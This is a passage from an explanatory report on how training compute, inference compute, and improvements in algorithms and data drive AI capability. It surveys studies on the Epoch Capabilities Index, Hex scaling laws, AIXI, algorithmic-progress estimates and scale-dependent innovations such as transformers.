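Here c is the model's ECI, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose ECI equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to all the models and benchmarks together makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

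Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, fitted a straight line to ECI and the natural logarithm of training compute across many models. ECI rises by about 6.5 points per natural-log unit, meaning each time compute grows 2.72-fold. A tenfold increase is 2.303 such units, so it adds

6.5 × 2.303 ≈ 15 points,

or three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. What 15 points buys depends on the test. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. At 6.5 points per unit, that is 7 times the compute for ARC-AGI and about 220 times for WeirdML.

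The slope probably overstates the effect of compute alone. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer and built with better methods, so the slope includes some of the gains from software. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method behind the index, tried to avoid this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by comparing models of different sizes within three Llama families, since Meta had trained the models in each family in the same way. On the paper's scale, the slope was 0.168 within families and 0.22 across all models. Reducing the slope of 6.5 in the same proportion gives about 5 points per natural-log unit of compute, or 11 per tenfold increase.

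That lower figure is uncertain too. Each of the three families had only four models, and the families' slopes range from 8 to 14 points per tenfold increase. Developers have also said little about their training compute since 2024, so outsiders have to estimate it. A single score also hides differences in what models do well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall score predicted. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

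### Trading training for thinking time

Board games allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can control the difficulty of the task and know what perfect play is. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks learned through AlphaZero, DeepMind's method in which a program improves by playing against itself. The program searches through possible continuations before each move, so it uses compute during play as well as in training.

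Jones measured strength with Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points, enough to win roughly 95% of games against the weaker version. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the odds are the same if each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Hex may work similarly, with extra compute giving a player more strategies to choose from, but Jones calls this only a coincidence so far.

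Harder problems needed much more compute. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9 × 9 board took more than 100,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Play improved smoothly as compute increased, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar power laws in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers, although some hold over only part of the range.

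Jones then varied how many positions the program examined before each move. Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play with no loss of strength, and vice versa. Jones was surprised that compute during play helped so much. The likely reason is that training has to prepare the program for every position it might meet, while a search during play only has to solve the position on the board.

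A given network stopped improving once its search was large enough, and the largest search tested examined only 512 positions. Hex has a highest possible level of play, which science and engineering may not have.

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues use earlier research from Epoch AI to estimate that one extra ECI point is worth 16% to 35% more inference compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, it would replace a 9- to 90-fold increase in inference compute. Jones's 15-fold figure is within that range, but this estimate combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

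### What longer reasoning adds

Developers have relied heavily on this exchange since September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and every step uses inference compute. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

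Given the slopes above, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute should by itself add 8 to 10 points a year. Models without long reasoning gained only 6 points a year, even with better software. Either the slopes are still too high, or developers increased the training compute of those models by less than fivefold a year.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini, a small reasoning model running at its highest effort setting, scored 2.16. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released five months later, does not use long reasoning and scored 2.09. Every model that set a new record in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

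Some of this gain comes from changes in training rather than from inference compute. Developers now also train reasoning models on problems with answers that a program can check, and reward correct solutions. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages of training have begun to use at least as much compute as the original training on text. The Chinchilla formula doesn't cover them, and Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for this kind of training remain largely unpublished. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the 14 points a year comes from longer thinking and how much from better training.

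Longer reasoning makes the hardware-limit argument harder to apply, because a model's training compute no longer determines how well it can perform. But each answer also takes more inference compute, so a company short of chips can use very long reasoning only on a few important problems.

### The theoretical maximum

These measurements cover only systems that exist. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also co-authors of Genewein's report, proposed a definition of intelligence that applies to any possible system. They score an agent by how well it does on average across all tasks that a computer could simulate:

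Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a world with a rule for giving rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The sum runs over all computable environments.

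Hutter also described the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, which researchers also call Universal AI. It works as follows:

1. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world it is in, and starts by giving simpler ones more weight.
2. After each observation, it gives more weight to the environments that made the observation likely and less to the others.
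3. It chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward, averaged over all the environments by weight. This includes exploring when the information is likely to be useful later.

No finite computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them ever finish. Simplified versions do run, and in principle they improve with more compute. But each extra bit of allowed program length doubles the number of programs that a brute-force version must check. Genewein and colleagues say that such versions need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains in intelligence.

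The definition has weaknesses. It averages over a vast number of artificial worlds that nobody cares about, and its weights depend on the programming language used to measure K. A specialised system can also beat AIXI on a narrow set of tasks. The theory is still relevant to the hardware-limit argument, because the definition does not single out the human level, and its maximum, which assumes unlimited compute, is a limit on how much an agent can learn from its data.

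AIXI depends on predicting what comes next as well as possible, and developers train language models to do the same by lowering the error L. Genewein and colleagues regard this training as a limited approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale. This gives some reason to expect more compute to keep helping, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

### Which advantages grow with compute?

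Genewein and colleagues focus mainly on the gap between AGI, which they define as about the level of a median person, and artificial superintelligence (ASI). By their definition, ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They discuss four routes from AGI to ASI: more compute and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves AI.

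They list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, and argue that all six grow with faster or more plentiful compute:

- taking in and producing information faster
- thinking faster, or following more lines of thought at once
- holding more in working memory and memorising more
- moving to a different or better computer
- making exact copies, including everything the original has learned
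- sharing experience directly between copies

People benefit from faster computers too, but they can't speed up their own thinking or make copies of an expert. The gap between AI and people should therefore widen as compute grows, even if each model stays at human level. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

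The list makes a convincing case that capability rises with added computation, but it includes no estimate of how fast. A system that thinks ten times as fast has ten times as many thoughts, but it may not make ten times as many discoveries. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical systems gains from working together.

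They describe two possibilities for the rate of return. If each equal gain in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They say nobody can give a definitive answer, and AIXI doesn't provide one, because the theory doesn't specify how quickly practical systems approach the maximum. The philosopher David Thorstad has used diminishing returns to argue against runaway self-improvement.

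The answer depends partly on the unit used to measure capability. ECI follows the first pattern, since each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. But when Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by how long the tasks take people. On that measure, a gain of 11 to 15 points from ten times the compute would mean tasks five to eight times as long, which is close to proportional growth. The link between the two measures may not hold for newer models, and METR's tasks mostly involve software.

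Genewein and colleagues also warn against treating intelligence as a simple product of compute. Brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, even with more hardware. The big gains came when researchers found ways to search far fewer possibilities.

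## How fast do better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed?

Each year, researchers need less computation to train a model with a given ability. For language models, most estimates are that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 20 a year. The rate matters to the argument about hardware limits because, at a factor of 3 a year, better software takes a little over four years to make up for a hundredfold shortage of hardware, but at a factor of 10 it takes two.

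### Two ways to measure it

One way to measure this is to track the least training compute anyone has used to reach a fixed score. Researchers list each model that reached the score with less compute than every earlier model, plot compute against release date and draw a line through the points. The steeper the line falls, the faster software is improving. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained well-known image classifiers and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the best program of 2012, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

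Comparing two models gives a rough estimate of how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train each, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and university subjects. To estimate how much more training compute GPT-3 would have needed to match the newer model, Ho looked at how MMLU scores rise with training compute among OpenAI's models without long reasoning. He estimates a factor of 2 to 5 for each year between the two models, which compounds over five years to a factor of between 32 and about 3,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers and so uses more inference compute.

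Aaron Scher applied the method to many more models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and drew a separate line for each of about a dozen score levels on an index that averages several benchmarks. On the median line, the computation needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average gives about 60-fold, because a few lines are extremely steep.

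The other way is to fit a formula to all the models at once, including those that set no record. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu introduced this method for image recognition in 2022. Ho and colleagues then applied it to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, with "effective" numbers that grow every year:

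N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication year and Y₀ is a reference year. The researchers fit p and q to the data. If p were 0.5, a model would perform like one published a year earlier with 65% more parameters. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and preferred those that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their main version implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for nearly the same range, 2-fold to 6-fold per year.

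In their 2025 paper on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues used a simpler formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln(training compute), and b is the quality of the software. The three Llama families give k = 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168) = e^1.77, or about 6. This factor depends heavily on k, and is 4 with the slope from Llama 2 alone and 20 with the slope from Llama 3.1.

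### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson fitted a formula to 809 models, allowing each major developer its own level of efficiency. They found that progress common to all developers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That is a factor of about 3.4 a year, counting from the middle of their first period to the middle of their last. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated a factor of 3 a year using their own statistical model.

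In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible. Contestants publish their code and training records, so estimating the computation used takes much less guesswork. With the data and model size fixed, the computation needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since GPT-2 in 2019. Including a rough estimate for better use of data raises that factor to 2.2.

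Anson Ho reviewed most of this evidence, and his best guess is that better algorithms and data cut the computation needed across all training by a factor of 10 each year. He gives an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50, and warns that his best guess could change from day to day.

| Source | Method | Models from | Times less compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020), images | Least compute for a fixed score | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
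| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), images | Statistical fit | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical fit | 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, with later data) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical fit | up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 (across Llama families) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical fit | up to 2025 | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| MIRI (2025) | Least compute for a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 16–60; forecast 20 | 2–200 (80%, forecast) |
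| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | Statistical fit with developer effects | 2022–2025 | 3.4 | – |
| Gundlach (2026) | Contest records | 2019–2026 | 1.6; 2.2 with data | – |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement from earlier estimates | recent | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates and found that efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He gave the most weight to the falling cost of running models because he wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. His figure is therefore not a correction to the higher estimates for training.

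### Why the estimates disagree

Outsiders can only roughly estimate training compute, and many of the trend lines are based on only a handful of models, so a single odd pair can produce an absurd rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the compute needed would fall about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. In one of MIRI's trend lines, it falls 30,000-fold a year.

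Laboratories also differ in skill. Anson Ho admits that one of his statistical models assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which is false. If the later AI models in a sample come mostly from the best laboratories, those laboratories' skill looks like progress over time. Whitfill argued that, for this reason, the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times lower than Ho's estimate, or might be higher.

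Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varies widely within a single company. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. That difference is larger than the 7.5-fold gain that all developers shared.

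The biggest gap in the data is in post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Ho and colleagues left it out of their 2024 estimate. Yet Anson Ho cites estimates that single post-training techniques often improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and that the gains of early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase. Anthropic has published a figure of threefold improvement a year from post-training, but gave no reasoning for it. Without public records of post-training compute, outsiders cannot work out a reliable trend.

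Estimates also depend on which ability researchers measure. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a mathematics test, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, perhaps because developers had been working hard on mathematics. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured gain depends on model size and on which older model researchers use for comparison.

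Steven Byrnes, the physicist who expects AGI to need very little hardware, is sceptical of the high figures. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that, apart from the transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models), core learning methods have probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He tests this against nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000, which is 600 times as much. Byrnes guesses that the saving breaks down as follows:

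6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the machines) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Removing the hardware's contribution leaves a factor of 100 in seven years, or 1.9 times a year. Byrnes calls himself far from an expert, and the split between hardware and software is a guess, but the result agrees fairly well with Gundlach's 2.2. Both figures describe small models that match an ability from 2019, and neither includes the reasoning training that has greatly improved recent models. They make 60 times a year hard to believe as a long-run average for the basic methods, but they don't rule out 10 times a year for software as a whole since 2023.

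### Catching up with an old ability

Scher's high figures make more sense as a measure of catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after someone has reached it. Frontier progress is how much software improvements raise the best ability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. The hardware-limit argument depends on frontier progress, because no one has yet built an AI that matches humans at everything, so there is nothing to catch up with.

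Catching up to the best model is usually easier than building it first. Developers who come later know that the goal is possible, and they can often copy published methods. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 3% of the compute. But someone had to train BERT first, and a company that already has the best model has no better one to copy. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate for this reason.

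One critic objected that Scher's rates are measured from inefficient models. Meta and xAI are thought to have used huge amounts of compute to train Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 to make up for less efficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, the next company to reach it appears to have made a large advance. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, with a similar score and apparently much less training compute, but software is very unlikely to have improved that much in a week.

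When Scher reran the analysis without those models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic accepted that they weren't the main cause. The starting points are still a problem, because the data leave out many closed models that may have reached the same scores with less compute. Even so, the critic predicted that the compute needed to match one leading DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher and the critic disagreed much less about catch-up than about what it shows about the frontier.

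Mertens and colleagues also find that the compute major developers needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold in a little over two years at most. When small developers are included, the drop is nearly 8,000-fold. At the frontier, by contrast, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to training compute.

That last figure probably overstates compute's contribution. It comes from comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, between which compute grew nearly 5,000-fold by the paper's estimate. At the usual rate of five times a year, compute would have grown only about 25-fold in two years. Llama 2 was the best early model in the paper's data, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much larger model. Starting from GPT-4 would attribute more of the improvement to software.

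Catching up to an existing level of performance is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost has fallen by a factor of 13 each year since 2023. Both estimates are for the cost of running models, and Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the reduction due to algorithms.

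Genewein and colleagues consider a slower rate, with the computation needed for a job falling to a quarter each year, and assume that companies stop increasing their spending on chips. A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A hardware shortage would then delay the spread of an ability more than prevent it, and a rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute would miss increasingly capable models.

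### How much of the growth comes from software?

Genewein and colleagues calculated that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, before rounding, by multiplying three factors. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the product into a sum, software accounts for 45% of the growth, spending for 38% and better chips for 17%.

Their hardware figures cover all AI chips. For the largest training runs, multiplying the growth rates for compute per dollar and cost on Epoch AI's dashboard gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. The dashboard has no rate for software, so the table below uses both 3 and 10.

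| Growth per year | All AI chips | Largest training runs, software at 3 | Largest training runs, software at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Spending | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Software | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Effective compute | 11 | 16 | 52 |
| Software's share of growth | 45% | 40% | 58% |

Software therefore contributes about half of the growth, and its share may be rising. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. New chip sales are now growing only 2.5 times a year. If that continues, growth in total capacity will slow towards 2.5 times a year, and software progress of 3 times a year would then account for more than half of the combined growth.

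But multiplying the factors can count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed that software improves about 4-fold a year. Byrnes points out that this would mean a 16,000-fold improvement in seven years, and suspects that some of it should be counted as hardware progress. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It then buys more chips, which are harder to connect, so the share falls to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei might count that recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in software, but anyone measuring the company's compute has already counted the new chips at full value.

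Estimates that count operations instead of dollars mostly avoid this problem. In the training contest that Gundlach studied, nearly all the time saved since 2024 came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the chips sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1, but the original program was already well tuned, so there may have been more to gain from better chip use in earlier years.

### Old programs on new machines

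Another way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to test new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider did this in 2020 with SAT solvers, programs that check whether any combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. According to a review by Ho and colleagues (2024), solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Two decades of better software therefore improved performance about as much as two decades of better hardware.

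Karpathy tried something similar with a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. He kept the network the same size but trained it with modern methods, and it made 60% fewer errors. That fits the SAT result, but it doesn't show how much compute the new methods would save on a larger problem.

Progress outside AI has usually been slower. Koch and colleagues compared programs from about 2001 and 2020 for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. The newer software was 9 times as fast, or 50 times as fast on problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Faster machines gave a further 20-fold speedup. Over 19 years, the software gains come to only 1.1 to 1.2 times a year. These averages leave out the most useful gains. On a recent set of test problems, 62% went from taking more than a day to 104 seconds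 on average.

Algorithms in any one field may not improve quickly. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied more than 100 families of algorithms and found that, for problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% had improved faster than hardware. Many others had barely improved.

Software progress in these fields also depended partly on hardware. The mathematician Robert Bixby found that linear programming software became more than 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995, but some of the more advanced methods became practical only because computers got faster.

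## Do software gains themselves depend on more hardware?

Language-model software may depend on faster computers just as linear programming software did. Some improvements save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs. Such a scale-dependent improvement might cut the compute needed for a small model 5-fold and for a very large one 500-fold. The usual estimates count the full 500-fold saving as software progress, although most of it appeared only because developers bought more chips. If most past gains were like this, freezing hardware would also slow software progress, which would support the software premise of the hardware-limit argument.

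### Removing innovations one at a time

The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ho and colleagues had estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

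The researchers built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version. After each change, they retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

| Component | What it does | Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Shapes each unit's output | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
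| Position encoding | Marks the order of tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Normalisation | Keeps numbers in a stable range | After each layer to before it | 1.87-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large each adjustment is | Several schedules | Under 1.05-fold |
| Optimiser | Turns errors into adjustments | SGD to AdamW | 1.87-fold |

These savings also overlap. When the team reverted four components at once, the modern versions saved only 1.33-fold, although the savings measured separately multiply to 3.43-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping parts one by one therefore makes each look more important than it is.

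The team also built an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. At this small scale, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the modern transformer, or 7.9 times as much in a revised version of the paper.

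For three other improvements the researchers relied on published estimates. These were 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is

6.28 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 60,

which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

### Why the transformer's lead grows

The team found the missing factor when it trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

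A little algebra shows why. Suppose the avoidable part of the error is a × C^(−α) for an LSTM trained with compute C, and b × C^(−β) for a transformer. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs some larger amount C_L, where

a × C_L^(−α) = b × C^(−β).

Solving for the transformer's advantage gives

C_L / C = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1).

If α and β are equal, the last term is 1 and the advantage is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the transformer's error falls more steeply and its advantage grows with C. Between the two measurements, compute rose 30-fold and the advantage about 4-fold, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by roughly 2.6.

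The team found one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla researchers showed in 2022 that training data should grow as fast as model size. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more and more in large ones.

For a typical leading model of 2023, which the team took to use 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the combined saving is

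725 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 7,000.

Gundlach and colleagues give the exact figure as 6,930, within a factor of 3.2 of the 22,000 they set out to explain. The two scale-dependent changes account for 89% of the 6,930 on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation is the weak point. As Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, yet the team extended the curves to about 10²³ FLOP for 2025, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run and six beyond the largest LSTM. The slopes could change over that range.

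The LSTMs might also have done better with different settings. Turning off one standard setting lowered one LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Earlier studies disagree about the slope. One on speech found a steeper slope for transformers, while one on translation found little difference between transformers and designs that were partly LSTM.

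Later work on mixture-of-experts models has strengthened the case that software gains depend on hardware. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two newer studies of these models. One found a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the saving grows with compute, so the MIT team's constant factor of 2 was probably too low for large models.

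The usual measurements of software progress are hard to interpret because some software improvements help more at larger scales. Suppose every developer had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of the training runs. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the usual method would still show years of software progress, because transformers' advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing with scale.

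Forethought uses the MIT results to estimate how much efficiency would have improved with less hardware. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the growing scale of leading models, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

### If training compute stopped growing

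Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what scale-dependence could mean for the future. The usual assumption is that capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms then help only while there is enough compute to use them. Here is how the two formulas compare, in arbitrary units:

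| | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Algorithms twice as good | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms 100 times better again | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Same algorithms, 10 times the compute | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

In the third row, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms doesn't raise capability, which stays at T², or 100, until there is more hardware. In the fourth row, ten times the compute raises capability a hundredfold. Someone who expected compute to contribute only a factor of 10 would credit the other factor of 10 to new software, even though nobody had invented any.

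Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard stop. In the MIT experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stay at its current value if compute stopped growing. The experiments can't show how much a new algorithm might add to that.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest how software could keep improving without more compute. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected hardware to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only on small runs, which their companies would soon abandon. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for ways to get more out of runs of a fixed size, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, in which inventors work on whatever the available resources make worth inventing.

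The training contest that Gundlach studied provides some evidence of what such a search can achieve. Its contestants aim at a small fixed target, and their progress of about 1.6-fold a year is slower than most estimates for the field as a whole. They have far fewer people and much less money than a leading company, so a determined effort by such a company might do better.

The amount of compute available when growth stops also matters. Forethought describes larger training runs as opening up new pools of algorithms. Researchers have had years to explore methods that work at 10²⁰ FLOP but very little time to explore those that become useful at 10²⁷. If hardware froze at today's level, they would still have recently opened pools to search. Nobody knows how much progress those pools would yield, and past pools may be a poor guide.

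### How much of the progress is better data?

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training data explains much of the large measured gains that researchers credit to algorithms, and that few recent changes to the algorithms themselves have had a large effect. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an extra training stage that comes before it, and both depend heavily on good datasets.

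Early developers trained models on barely sorted web pages. Developers now filter out poor text, adjust the mix of subjects, pay experts to write new material and use synthetic data generated by other models. Ho adds that Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, measures how much better datasets and better model-building recipes each reduced the compute needed for training. The experimenters took a published recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching recipes over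 the same period cut it 3.7-fold.

The two savings overlap, like those in the MIT experiments. Changing both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold gain (12 × 3.7) expected if they didn't overlap. The experimenters also warn that their models were too small to benefit from many of the newer recipes, which are often meant to keep very large training runs stable.

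Filtering may help small models more than large ones, because a small model has little capacity for useless text. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm at high compute. So the experiment supports Millidge's view for small models but doesn't show how much of the progress in frontier models came from data.

Distillation can also seem to save compute, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small "student" model, not its larger "teacher". In the proportions of BERT and DistilBERT, training the teacher takes 100 units of compute and training the student takes 3. The student then looks 33 times as efficient, although the two together took 103 units. The same applies to training on synthetic data from a larger model.

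Distillation mostly helps others catch up, but Byrnes mentions a variant that could also improve the best models, in which developers train a model to quickly reach answers that previously took long reasoning. Producing that long reasoning uses inference compute, which is easy to overlook.

If Millidge is right, a hardware freeze would slow software progress less than the MIT results suggest, because a developer can use better data without a larger training run. Ho, writing in early 2026, notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependence does, although better data could also make the scaling slope steeper.

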